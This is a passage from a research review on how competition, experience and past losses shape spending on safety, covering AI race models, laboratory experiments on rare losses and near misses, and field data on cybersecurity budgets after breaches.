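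If the risk is low enough, the firms always race. At intermediate levels there are two equilibria, one in which they race and one in which both hold back, advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. If the risk is high, the only equilibrium is the one in which they hold back.

Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and by 10 percent if both developed AI no faster than safety knowledge allowed. If racing adds a constant risk of disaster, holding back is more profitable for both firms only when that risk exceeds 10 percent a year, the growth they would give up. They would accept a 9 percent yearly risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to persuade to slow down if they also cared about harm to others.

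The two firms in this model don't pay for safety knowledge, so it describes prevention by delay rather than by spending. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead to premature release, but that a firm may also wait in order to free-ride on its rivals' experiments.

### A larger lead and cheaper compute

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, how careful the leader can be depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to choose a level below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning would then be at most *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent chance of disaster,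 while a lead of 1 allows complete safety.

In practice, a developer can buy part of its lead. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance *p* and safety *s*:

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α/*p*^θ

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute for performance and safety, *A* and *B* are measures of productivity, and α and β show how strongly results respond to more compute. The number θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety is in the form of odds, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance that the developer causes no disaster. Each developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. It chooses both amounts of compute to maximize

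σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

where σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and *d* is what a disaster would cost the developer. The prize for winning is 1. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria by computer and checked their general claims at many combinations of values, without proving them.

Cheaper compute can make identical developers either safer or more dangerous. If each developer doubled its compute for both safety and capability, the odds of avoiding a disaster, *s*, would change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, those odds rise by 19 percent if θ = 0.5 but fall by 16 percent if θ = 1.5. A higher price for compute therefore improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

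Giving one developer cheap compute has an equally mixed effect. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer keep up and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger. Even helping the developer that has more to lose from a disaster can backfire if its rival neglects safety to keep up and the more careful developer can't offset the added risk. The result for a large subsidy assumes that performance is useful only for winning the race. A real developer with a secure lead might still prefer to spend on better models rather than safety, because customers would pay for them.

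A larger lead tends to make the leader safer, but it can make the developers behind it less careful. The effect on the overall safety of the race depends partly on whether a losing developer's AI can also cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can.

### What competitors know about each other

In the table of disaster probabilities, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns it has a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. But more information does not always increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

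In a different model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, according to Jensen and colleagues, making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break an informal understanding to go slowly.

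Information seems most useful when firms can respond to each other over time. If they make a single decision and can't reassure each other, learning that the race is close may only make them hurry. The first case is more realistic for frontier developers, who release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, though one decisive breakthrough would bring them closer to the single race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

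### Customers who pay for safer models

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes customers who pay a developer for safety, which these race models leave out. The developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency is willing to pay for a safer model.

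The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before they compete for customers. A business's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*N*^β

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *b* is the extra cost when *N* = 1, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The β here measures how quickly more training reduces errors. The formula for the avoidable cost has the same form as one of the breach functions in the Gordon-Loeb model.

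Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, but some of the profit it gains is profit they lose. With five businesses selling similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas imply that they aim for 1.9 times as much safety training as they would if they maximized their joint profit.

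That comparison is between businesses that compete and businesses that cooperate, so it does not mean that adding competitors always increases safety. In the same example, each business aims for about 20 percent less training when there are five businesses instead of two, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

In the basic model, the developer does not pay for accidents, but it still has an incentive to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer product. Its training helps every customer, so the return on training rises with the number of customers. But the developer has to bargain over the fee and receives only part of the benefit, so it can invest less than would be best for the industry.

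The model covers errors that businesses notice and that cost them money, such as bad advice or offensive replies, provided they are frequent enough for more training to reduce them predictably. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A hospital might pay more for an AI system that makes fewer record-keeping mistakes, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. The hospital would bear only a tiny part of that harm, and it would still be exposed if other customers bought a more dangerous system. Market demand can therefore increase a developer's total safety spending while doing little to reduce the worst risks.

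### How much society should spend

For a harm that could kill everyone, the relevant budget is society's rather than one company's. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income, *s*, people should give up to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The answer satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

where δ is the probability of extinction and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. With a 1 percent risk and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so spending should be about 1.8 percent of GDP.

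This calculation is rough because η and δ both change with spending. Jones's full model assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent after ten years. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This result gives no weight to future generations. Giving them a modest weight raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

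The answer depends heavily on what the money can achieve, which is the only assumption that varies in the next table. The first row follows from Jones's formula, and the others are his results.

| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
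| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Even a danger of this size does not justify spending that is too ineffective, and if spending is very effective, a smaller budget is enough. To allow for the uncertainty, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third. When the risks ranged up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best budget was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

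These shares measure how often an answer appears within the ranges Jones chose, not the probability that the answer is right. His model also assumes that spending can never increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, objected that reducing the risk is hard and worried about the effects of suddenly spending $100 billion a year. If some of that money sped up dangerous research, the best budget could be much smaller or depend mainly on who received it.

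Jones's calculation shows how far private and social incentives could differ. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A developer that counted only the lives of its 5,000 employees would value avoiding the same risk at $500 million.

### What the models predict

Researchers could test some of these ideas with records of developers' spending and release dates. The race models predict that a developer will devote a smaller share of its resources to safety, or shorten its tests, when a competitor catches up. If Tsoy's mechanism matters, safety work should concentrate on errors that cost business customers money, and models that make fewer such errors should sell for higher prices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely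 to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. This supports the idea that players respond to each other, but it does not show how strongly a real company would respond.

Some of the behavior these models predict could also have other causes. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that a firm may benefit from a believable promise to go more slowly, because its rivals would then slow down too. Firms may also support common rules for selfish reasons, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the heads of several other developers voiced support. Their statements fit the model, but they could also reflect genuine concern about the danger or, as some critics suspect, a wish to protect established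 firms from competition.

Even with complete spending records, we would not know the most important numbers: how likely a catastrophe is and how much safety spending reduces that risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume a direct link between a team's safety choice and the probability of disaster, and Jensen and colleagues assume how much compute improves safety. Jones has to assume both the initial risk and how much of it money can remove. If a developer halved its safety budget after a rival caught up, the records would show that competition had affected its spending, but not whether the risk of catastrophe had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from 5 percent to 10 percent.

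## Laboratory experiments on rare losses

In laboratory experiments, where researchers set the probability of a loss, how well people protect themselves depends partly on whether they read about the risk or learn about it from experience.

### Reading the odds and learning them from outcomes

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions from description, in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from decisions from experience, in which they know only the outcomes they have seen. They give the example of childhood vaccination. Parents who look up a vaccine's side effects may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures. Their doctor, who has vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure, may worry less.

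In the experiment, 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds and payoffs. The others saw only two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money, at 2 cents a point. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students.

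| Option with the better average result | Alternative | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
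| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third pair most resembles a decision about prevention. A student could give up 3 points to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2. Most students who had read the odds gave up the 3 points, while most who had clicked did not. Neither choice was an expensive mistake, because the gamble was worse by only 0.2 points on average, less than half a cent. But in all six pairs, the rare outcome had less influence on students who had learned about it by clicking, although the difference in the second pair could be chance.

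One reason is that the students clicked little, a median of 15 times per pair, divided about equally between the buttons. Of the students, 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would predict. In the third pair, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected then took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Small samples have this effect even on people who draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Suppose 1,000 people each take 20 draws from a gamble with a 1 percent chance of a loss. About 818 of them never see a loss (0.99^20 is about 82 percent). Another 165 see one loss and, going only by their own draws, would put the probability at 5 percent. The average of all 1,000 estimates is still about 1 percent, but about four-fifths of the people estimate the risk at zero and the rest overestimate it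 at least fivefold. Companies that relied only on their own records would split in much the same way.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On its simpler measure, choices made from description and from experience differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points, much less than in the original experiment. Small samples were the largest cause of this gap. In 36 percent of the trials in which people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome.

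When Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which the outcomes people saw happened to match the true odds closely, a difference remained in five of the six problems with enough data. This suggests that small samples don't explain nearly all of the difference, as some critics had argued they did. People may also give more weight to what they saw last. In the Technion experiment, the later half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices and the earlier half 59 percent. Later evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found such an effect, nine found none and two found the opposite.

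The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but on the simpler measure it almost vanished when both were risky. Prevention rarely eliminates a risk, so spending decisions are usually between two risky options. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the best budget lowers the probability of a breach from 5 to 2.24 percent. The experiments give less reason to expect underweighting in such decisions. However, more than half of the choices between two risky options came from two studies, and few real budgets resemble a choice between small cash prizes.

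### When people know the odds and then gain experience

A company's managers usually have both a written estimate of a risk and their own years without a loss. When people know the odds and then choose repeatedly, their experience tends to influence them more than the odds do. Given a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they prefer the gamble. The average loss is the same for both options, so switching isn't an error, but people switch even though the odds haven't changed.

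In a 2011 experiment by Aric Shafran, described by Meyer (2012) in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, participants could pay a fixed fee to lower the probability of a loss by a known amount. Although they knew all the odds, they acted as if the latest outcomes had changed them. They bought more protection against frequent small losses than against rare large ones.

Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron (2006) studied how experience affects the use of safety devices. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable panel, which reduces the risk of theft. After two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. They probably had theft in mind when they bought the radio, but they had to decide again whether to detach the panel every time they parked, after days or weeks without a theft. This shows that buying protection and using it are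 separate decisions, and a budget records only the purchase. The drivers may have been right to stop, since detaching the panel is a nuisance and the risk on a given street may have been tiny.

*The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020) tested people's willingness to buy software updates. Participants operated a simulated system for 20 periods of ten rounds each and could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure costing 100 points. At a price of 10 points, the update was worth buying if it prevented more than a 10 percent chance of failure. Participants who heard that automatic updates existed made fewer updates by hand, but this difference disappeared with experience.

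### Preparing for simulated hurricanes

Meyer begins with a simple model of someone who can install storm shutters each year. Let *P*ₜ be the probability of installing them in year *t*:

*P*ₜ = α*P*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*x*ₜ₋₁

Here α measures habit, and *x* is 1 after a year with a storm and *d* after a year without one. *d* is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly an imagined storm motivates the person compared with a real one. In Meyer's example, a storm comes in 20 percent of years, *d* is 0.2, and α is 0.6. Shutters are worth buying every year, but in the long run this person buys them in only about 36 percent of years. From that average, a storm raises the probability of buying to 62 percent, and two quiet years bring it back to 35 percent. If imagined storms motivated the person as much as real ones, they would end up buying shutters every year.

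To see whether people behave this way, Meyer had 203 students and university staff protect a house worth 50,000 imaginary dollars through three hurricane seasons. They could watch each storm approach and knew how protection worked. The first half of the possible protection cost $100 for each tenth of the house's value covered, and full protection cost $2,500. Protection lasted for one storm. After each storm, a screen showed the damage and what it would have been without protection.

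Participants were fairly good at ignoring storms that posed no threat. But when full protection was the best choice, they bought 44 percent too little on average, and chose full protection only 33 percent of the time in the first season and 50 percent in the third. In the first season, damage and protection together cost them 274 percent more per storm than the best policy would have, and in the third, 186 percent more.

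When people bought protection, they bought more if the last two storms had cost them money, even after Meyer controlled for the current storm's strength and path and how much it worried them. Losses they avoided had no detectable effect. A storm whose damage their protection had prevented reduced their next purchase just as much as a storm that had never threatened them.

This is stronger evidence of a mistake than a company's budget cut after quiet years, because the company may be learning about an unknown risk, while Meyer's participants could already see how dangerous the next storm was. Still, the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The first half of the protection cost $500 and the second half $2,000, which probably made the cheaper option tempting. Only three of the 203 participants received a results-based payment, of up to $50.

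In a second experiment, with 130 new participants, half of the available protection lasted as long as a person owned the house and the other half expired each year. Full protection was worth buying immediately. Average protection rose above 80 percent by the end, higher than in the first experiment, but people renewed the expired part only gradually over the season, as storms arrived.

### Near misses

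Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often don't become more careful after a near miss, even though it is evidence that something can go wrong. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss in which luck saved the mission, or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

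In later experiments, participants made the risky decision themselves by planning the daily operations of a rover whose wheels could be damaged. All of them received data on past failures, but those who also read about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that the near misses made the danger feel smaller without necessarily lowering people's estimate of its probability. If that happens in a company, the estimated probability in a written risk assessment could stay the same while its readers take more risks.

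However, feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. A near miss suggests that trouble starts more often than expected, but also that it is less likely to end in disaster. Suppose a company estimates that trouble starts in 5 percent of years and that half of these cases end in disaster, so the yearly risk of disaster is 2.5 percent. The first estimate rests on as much evidence as one case in 20 years, and the company has almost no idea about the second (every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely). After a year with one near miss, the first estimate rises to 2/21, or 9.5 percent, and the second falls to one-third, so the yearly risk of disaster rises to 3.2 percent. If the company had ten times as much evidence for its first estimate, that estimate would rise only to 5.5 percent, and the yearly risk would fall to 1.8 percent. A near miss should therefore worry a company more if it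 had little idea how often trouble starts.

Research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. They are more inclined to protect themselves when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Meyer found that people bought slightly less protection against the next storm after one passed at a safe distance, but only if the storm that missed was among the strongest. The effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of South Carolina residents after Hurricane Bertha missed them in 1996. The study found no sign that this "false alarm" made them less willing to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

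### People who pay too much

Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey sold insurance in a laboratory experiment published in 1993. When the probability of a loss was very small, some people ignored it and offered nothing, while others offered far more than the expected loss. Such a split can be impossible to see in the average offer. For a 1 percent chance of losing $100, the expected loss is $1. If half the buyers offered nothing and half offered $2, the average offer would also be $1, although no buyer had offered that amount.

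People do not always neglect rare losses. Prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of choice under risk, holds that people overweight rare events when they read the probabilities, and many of the students who read the odds in the Technion experiment did so. Most of Meyer's participants fell somewhat short of the best level of protection, rather than splitting into two groups. Meyer's participants also faced storms repeatedly, so they had more experience to draw on than someone who reads about a risk and makes an offer.

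So it matters who sets a company's budget. Two directors could read the same estimate of a very small risk, and one might refuse to spend anything while the other wanted to spend far too much.

### From volunteers to companies and AI developers

Olschewski and colleagues (2023) note in *The future of decisions from experience* that most experiments of this kind use a simplified task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see numbers as feedback. A company has professional staff, written analyses and time to think, but it isn't obvious how much these help.

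Professional knowledge does not reliably protect people from the near-miss effect. NASA staff made the same error as students, and Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that professional risk experts also became less cautious after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. Dolan's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (2019) describes research suggesting that pilots may make similar mistakes after close calls. However, AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings. Both could be true if people whose job is to look for warnings find them and other experts don't. In most companies, though, the safety staff don't set the budget. Senior managers' priorities may also matter. *What Your Company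 Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports that recognition of near misses at NASA rose when leaders stressed safety and the project's importance.

Written analyses should help more, because they can include losses the company has never suffered and the number of attacks its defenses stopped. But Shafran's participants knew the odds and Meyer's could see the damage they had avoided, and both groups still chose according to their latest results. An analysis is more likely to influence a board that makes one decision a year with the figures in front of it than an engineer who must decide every day whether to follow a tedious procedure.

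A long horizon is less useful than it sounds, because a company may go so long without a rare loss that many of the people who remember the last one have left. Looking at what others do may not help either. *An Experimental Analysis of Learning from Experience about Natural-Hazards* (2005) reports an earlier simulation in which people copied the poor investment levels of those around them and gave up on learning too soon. A company that sets its security budget by the industry average could make the same mistakes.

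Frontier AI developers differ from all of these participants because they openly discuss their worst risks even though no such disaster has ever happened. If they relied only on experience, they would ignore those risks completely. But their descriptions of the risks are much less reliable than those given in a laboratory. A student at the Technion read that the chance of a loss was exactly 10 percent, whereas estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ enormously and no experiment can settle them. Experience can therefore still shift opinion, and a developer's staff might well feel safer after each release that goes smoothly.

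The experiments also suggest which precautions are most likely to erode. A safeguard that a developer builds once and leaves running resembles the permanent protection in Meyer's second experiment. Tests that staff must repeat before every release, delaying it each time, are more like the detachable radio panel. Meyer proposes making protection the default, so that people have to choose to remove it rather than choose to buy it. This might help with a safeguard that a product team finds inconvenient, though a default does little if someone can turn it off unnoticed.

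Anthropic raised its published risk estimate after learning that its bioweapon filters had been off, which is the opposite of how most people in these experiments responded to a near miss. This is encouraging, but a company is less likely to publish near misses it found reassuring.

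## Field data on spending before and after breaches and disasters

Researchers can compare what organizations do before and after a loss. Much of this research is on information security, because breaches are fairly common and US laws require companies to disclose many of them. There is also evidence from floods and storms, mostly about households and voters.

### Hospitals that invested before a breach

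Some security researchers think organizations should wait for attacks before they invest, which is sometimes the best strategy in the iterated weakest link model. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) tested this view on American hospitals. Johnson's Vanderbilt University summary, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, gives the opposing argument that looking for weak points in advance teaches an organization about its systems.

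Kwon and Johnson's study covers 2,386 healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009. They counted each organization's security controls, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. They called an investment proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it responded to one, then estimated how each kind was related to the rate of later security failures.

In a version of the analysis that values the controls at estimated market prices, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4 percent lower failure rate. For reactive investment, the difference was 0.2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 3 percent per unit, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from reactive investment.

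A direct comparison gave a much larger difference. At the same total investment, and where no legal requirement applied, proactive investors had a failure rate about 94 percent lower than reactive ones. The timing of purchases probably does not explain all of that difference. An organization becomes a reactive investor only after a breach, so this group probably includes more of the hospitals that attackers find attractive or easy to enter. This selection is the main threat to Kwon and Johnson's conclusion. They correct for some of it and control for hospital size and type. If careless hospitals miss more of their own breaches, the study understates the benefit of investing early.

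Each unit of proactive investment reduced the failure rate by about 1 percent where the law required security measures, compared with 4 percent where it did not. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* explains that an organization under a mandate may concentrate on satisfying it instead of studying the threats it faces. But the same analysis links the law to a much lower failure rate, at least among organizations that invested little, so the result does not imply that hospitals would be safer without legal requirements.

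A count of security controls also doesn't show whether anyone uses them properly. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish substantive adoption of security technology from symbolic adoption, which mainly makes an organization look responsible. In their study of US hospitals, those with more security technology did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018).

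Evidence from other industries is somewhat more encouraging. *The drivers of cyber risk*, an analysis of more than 100,000 incidents, found that financial companies suffered more attacks than other companies but had lower average costs. The paper attributes the lower costs to proportionately higher spending on security. But financial companies also differ from other companies in many other ways, including how closely regulators watch them.

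### What sets a security budget

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of security at large organizations. Of those who discussed their budgets, 88 percent said their budgets had grown, and nobody reported a cut. When asked why senior managers had become so supportive, most mentioned recent breaches in the news, especially the one at Anthem, a health insurer. So a loss at another company was often enough to raise spending.

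Five of the executives felt that senior management didn't support them adequately. Their organizations had not had any recent security problems and saw no reason to do more than regulations required. The director who wanted to cut the budget after ten quiet years reasoned the same way. Moore and colleagues point out that an organization can have had no problems and still be insecure.

Very few of the organizations compared the cost of prevention with the expected loss. One security chief avoided telling the board things like "there is a 20 percent chance of a $20 million breach in the next five years", because such arguments didn't seem to persuade executives. But a prevention budget requires this kind of estimate, which in this example implies an expected loss of $800,000 a year.

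The executives ranked industry best practice and formal risk frameworks as their top two methods for deciding which threats to address. Past attacks on their own organization came third, well ahead of attacks on others. Breaches elsewhere seem to have made money available, but an organization's own experience seems to have had more influence on how that money was spent.

Extra spending did not always increase protection. Forty percent of the executives had met some resistance to their budget requests, often because senior managers doubted that the security team could handle so many projects at once. Skilled staff were hard to find, and one organization had kept three positions open for months. A company that waits for a scare before it spends may therefore face a further delay before the spending improves its security, particularly if its competitors have had the same scare and are trying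 to hire the same people.

Slightly more than half of those asked thought their own organization spent too little, while 64 percent thought their peers spent too little and only 7 percent thought their peers spent about the right amount. But people who run security departments have a reason to want larger budgets. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. The interviews also took place soon after the Anthem breach, so they can't show whether budgets fell again once it left the news.

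Later research suggests that boards still react to the news. In interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, security experts said that directors without a security background often asked superficial questions or wanted to know whether an incident they had read about could happen to their company. Some companies may also react late because they can't afford to act earlier. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe and the United States and found that larger and high-tech firms tended to be more proactive, and that limited resources and a shortage of talent remained common obstacles.

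### What companies change after an attack

Companies may change little after an ordinary data breach. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) combined breach records with online job advertisements and found that a breach made a company two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. The effect was strongest three months after the company announced the breach. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which suggests that the companies were responding to a weakness in their computer security and not just to bad publicity.

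The probability of advertising a legal or public relations job rose by about the same amount. But when a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, companies shifted their recruitment toward security staff. The main weakness of this evidence is that it measures job advertisements, not hires or budgets. A company might instead have hired an outside security firm or trained its existing staff, though Bana and colleagues doubt that this affects their results much.

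Using data on 722 British firms, Shaikh and Siponen (2023) found in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* that more expensive breaches were more likely to lead to higher security investment, especially if an outsider had discovered the breach. This could be an emotional reaction, but an expensive breach that the company failed to notice is also good evidence that its defenses are poor, so a company that weighed the evidence correctly would respond in much the same way.

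*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which a successful attack gives a company no reason to change its policies if it already understood its cyber risk perfectly and had no trouble raising money. Such a company would already have expected to suffer a loss like this now and then.

The attacked companies did change how they oversaw risk. Kamiya and colleagues studied 307 successful attacks on 224 public US companies between 2005 and 2017. For attacks that exposed financial information, such as credit card numbers, they compared each company with a similar one that had not been attacked, from three years before the attack to three years after. An attack made the board or one of its committees 19 percentage points more likely to explicitly monitor risks to the whole company. The difference was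 16 points in the year of the attack and 29 points two years later, so the response showed no sign of fading in that time.

Boards also changed how they paid chief executives, though total pay did not change significantly. Bonuses fell by five percentage points as a share of total pay, and companies replaced some stock options with restricted stock. An option gains value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero, so it rewards risky decisions more than shares do.

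According to the model, these companies must have changed their view of the danger. They may have learned from the attack, or overreacted to a loss they had thought almost impossible. An earlier version of the paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), allows for both explanations.

Companies without a risk committee were more likely to be attacked in the first place, which weakens the comparison. The researchers matched companies by industry, size, debt, stock performance and volatility, and whether they had a large institutional shareholder, but not by how closely their boards had been watching risk. Some of the attacked companies may have been catching up with a practice that was spreading anyway. Board oversight also differs from prevention spending, although the published paper reports that attacked companies improved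 their information technology too. For example, the retailer Target announced $100 million of upgrades after hackers stole data on about 70 million customers in 2013.

### What a typical breach costs the company

Companies may react mildly to most breaches because most cost them little. Romanosky (2016) examined over 12,000 cyber incidents and estimated that a typical one costs a company about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. The typical cost was below $200,000, roughly what such a company spends on information security in a year, according to Protiviti's *How Expensive Are Cybersecurity Attacks and Data Breaches?* (2016). Romanosky told Insurance Journal (2016) that cyber risks "often aren't as big a deal as we think" compared with the other risks companies face.

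These figures give a typical company no obvious reason to spend more. If the Gordon-Loeb model's 37 percent limit applies, a security budget of $200,000 makes sense only if the company would otherwise expect to lose at least $540,000 a year. At $200,000 per incident, that is almost three incidents a year. A company with no security at all might well suffer that many, but the calculation doesn't show that a typical company is spending less than its own interests justify.

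Romanosky's figures leave out most of the harm to other people. According to *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures*, they include the company's costs for investigating a breach, notifying those affected, public relations, credit monitoring, lawsuits and fines. If a thief uses a customer's stolen details to borrow money, the customer's losses are counted only if they lead to a payment by the company. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, therefore accepts that attacks are cheap for companies but sees this as a market failure that governments need to address.

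The figures also leave out business that a company loses because people no longer trust it. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, a company's stock fell by an average of 0.84 percent, relative to what market movements would predict, in the three days around the announcement of an attack. Because the companies were very large, the average loss of market value was $495 million. For 21 attacks with cost data, direct costs and penalties explained only about 7 percent of the decline. But this calculation includes only attacks followed by a fall in the stock price, which exaggerates the damage, and a few very large losses dominate it. The average decline in value was $1.15 billion, while the median was $259 million. A review cited by Bana and colleagues put the usual fall after a data breach at 0.3 percent.

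Romanosky's study is also limited to recorded incidents. The data came from Advisen, whose database now belongs to Zywave. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) describes its sources as public material such as breach disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. A theft that a company never noticed, or had no duty to report, may not appear. Many unreported incidents are probably minor, and including them would make the typical cost even lower, but some, such as the theft of trade secrets, could be very expensive.

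Even if the records were complete, the typical cost would be the wrong number for setting a budget. Expected loss depends on the average, but the typical cost is a median, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst breaches are. If 99 breaches cost $200,000 each and one costs $100 million, the median is $200,000 but the average is about $1.2 million.

Breach costs have also risen a great deal since that study. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that the median yearly loss from a breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. In 2024, the costliest tenth of incidents averaged more than $28 million, so they alone added at least $2.8 million to the average cost. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a fifteenfold increase in the loss would raise the best budget about sixfold, from $1.24 million to $7.66 million. A company that still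 relied on its experience from the early 2010s could be spending far too little now, even if its budget was right at the time.

Some of the increase could come from changes in which incidents get recorded. Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on public disclosure. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, of which roughly 38,000 led to recorded payments. But claims data exclude uninsured companies and losses that policies don't cover.

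### Voters and disaster preparedness

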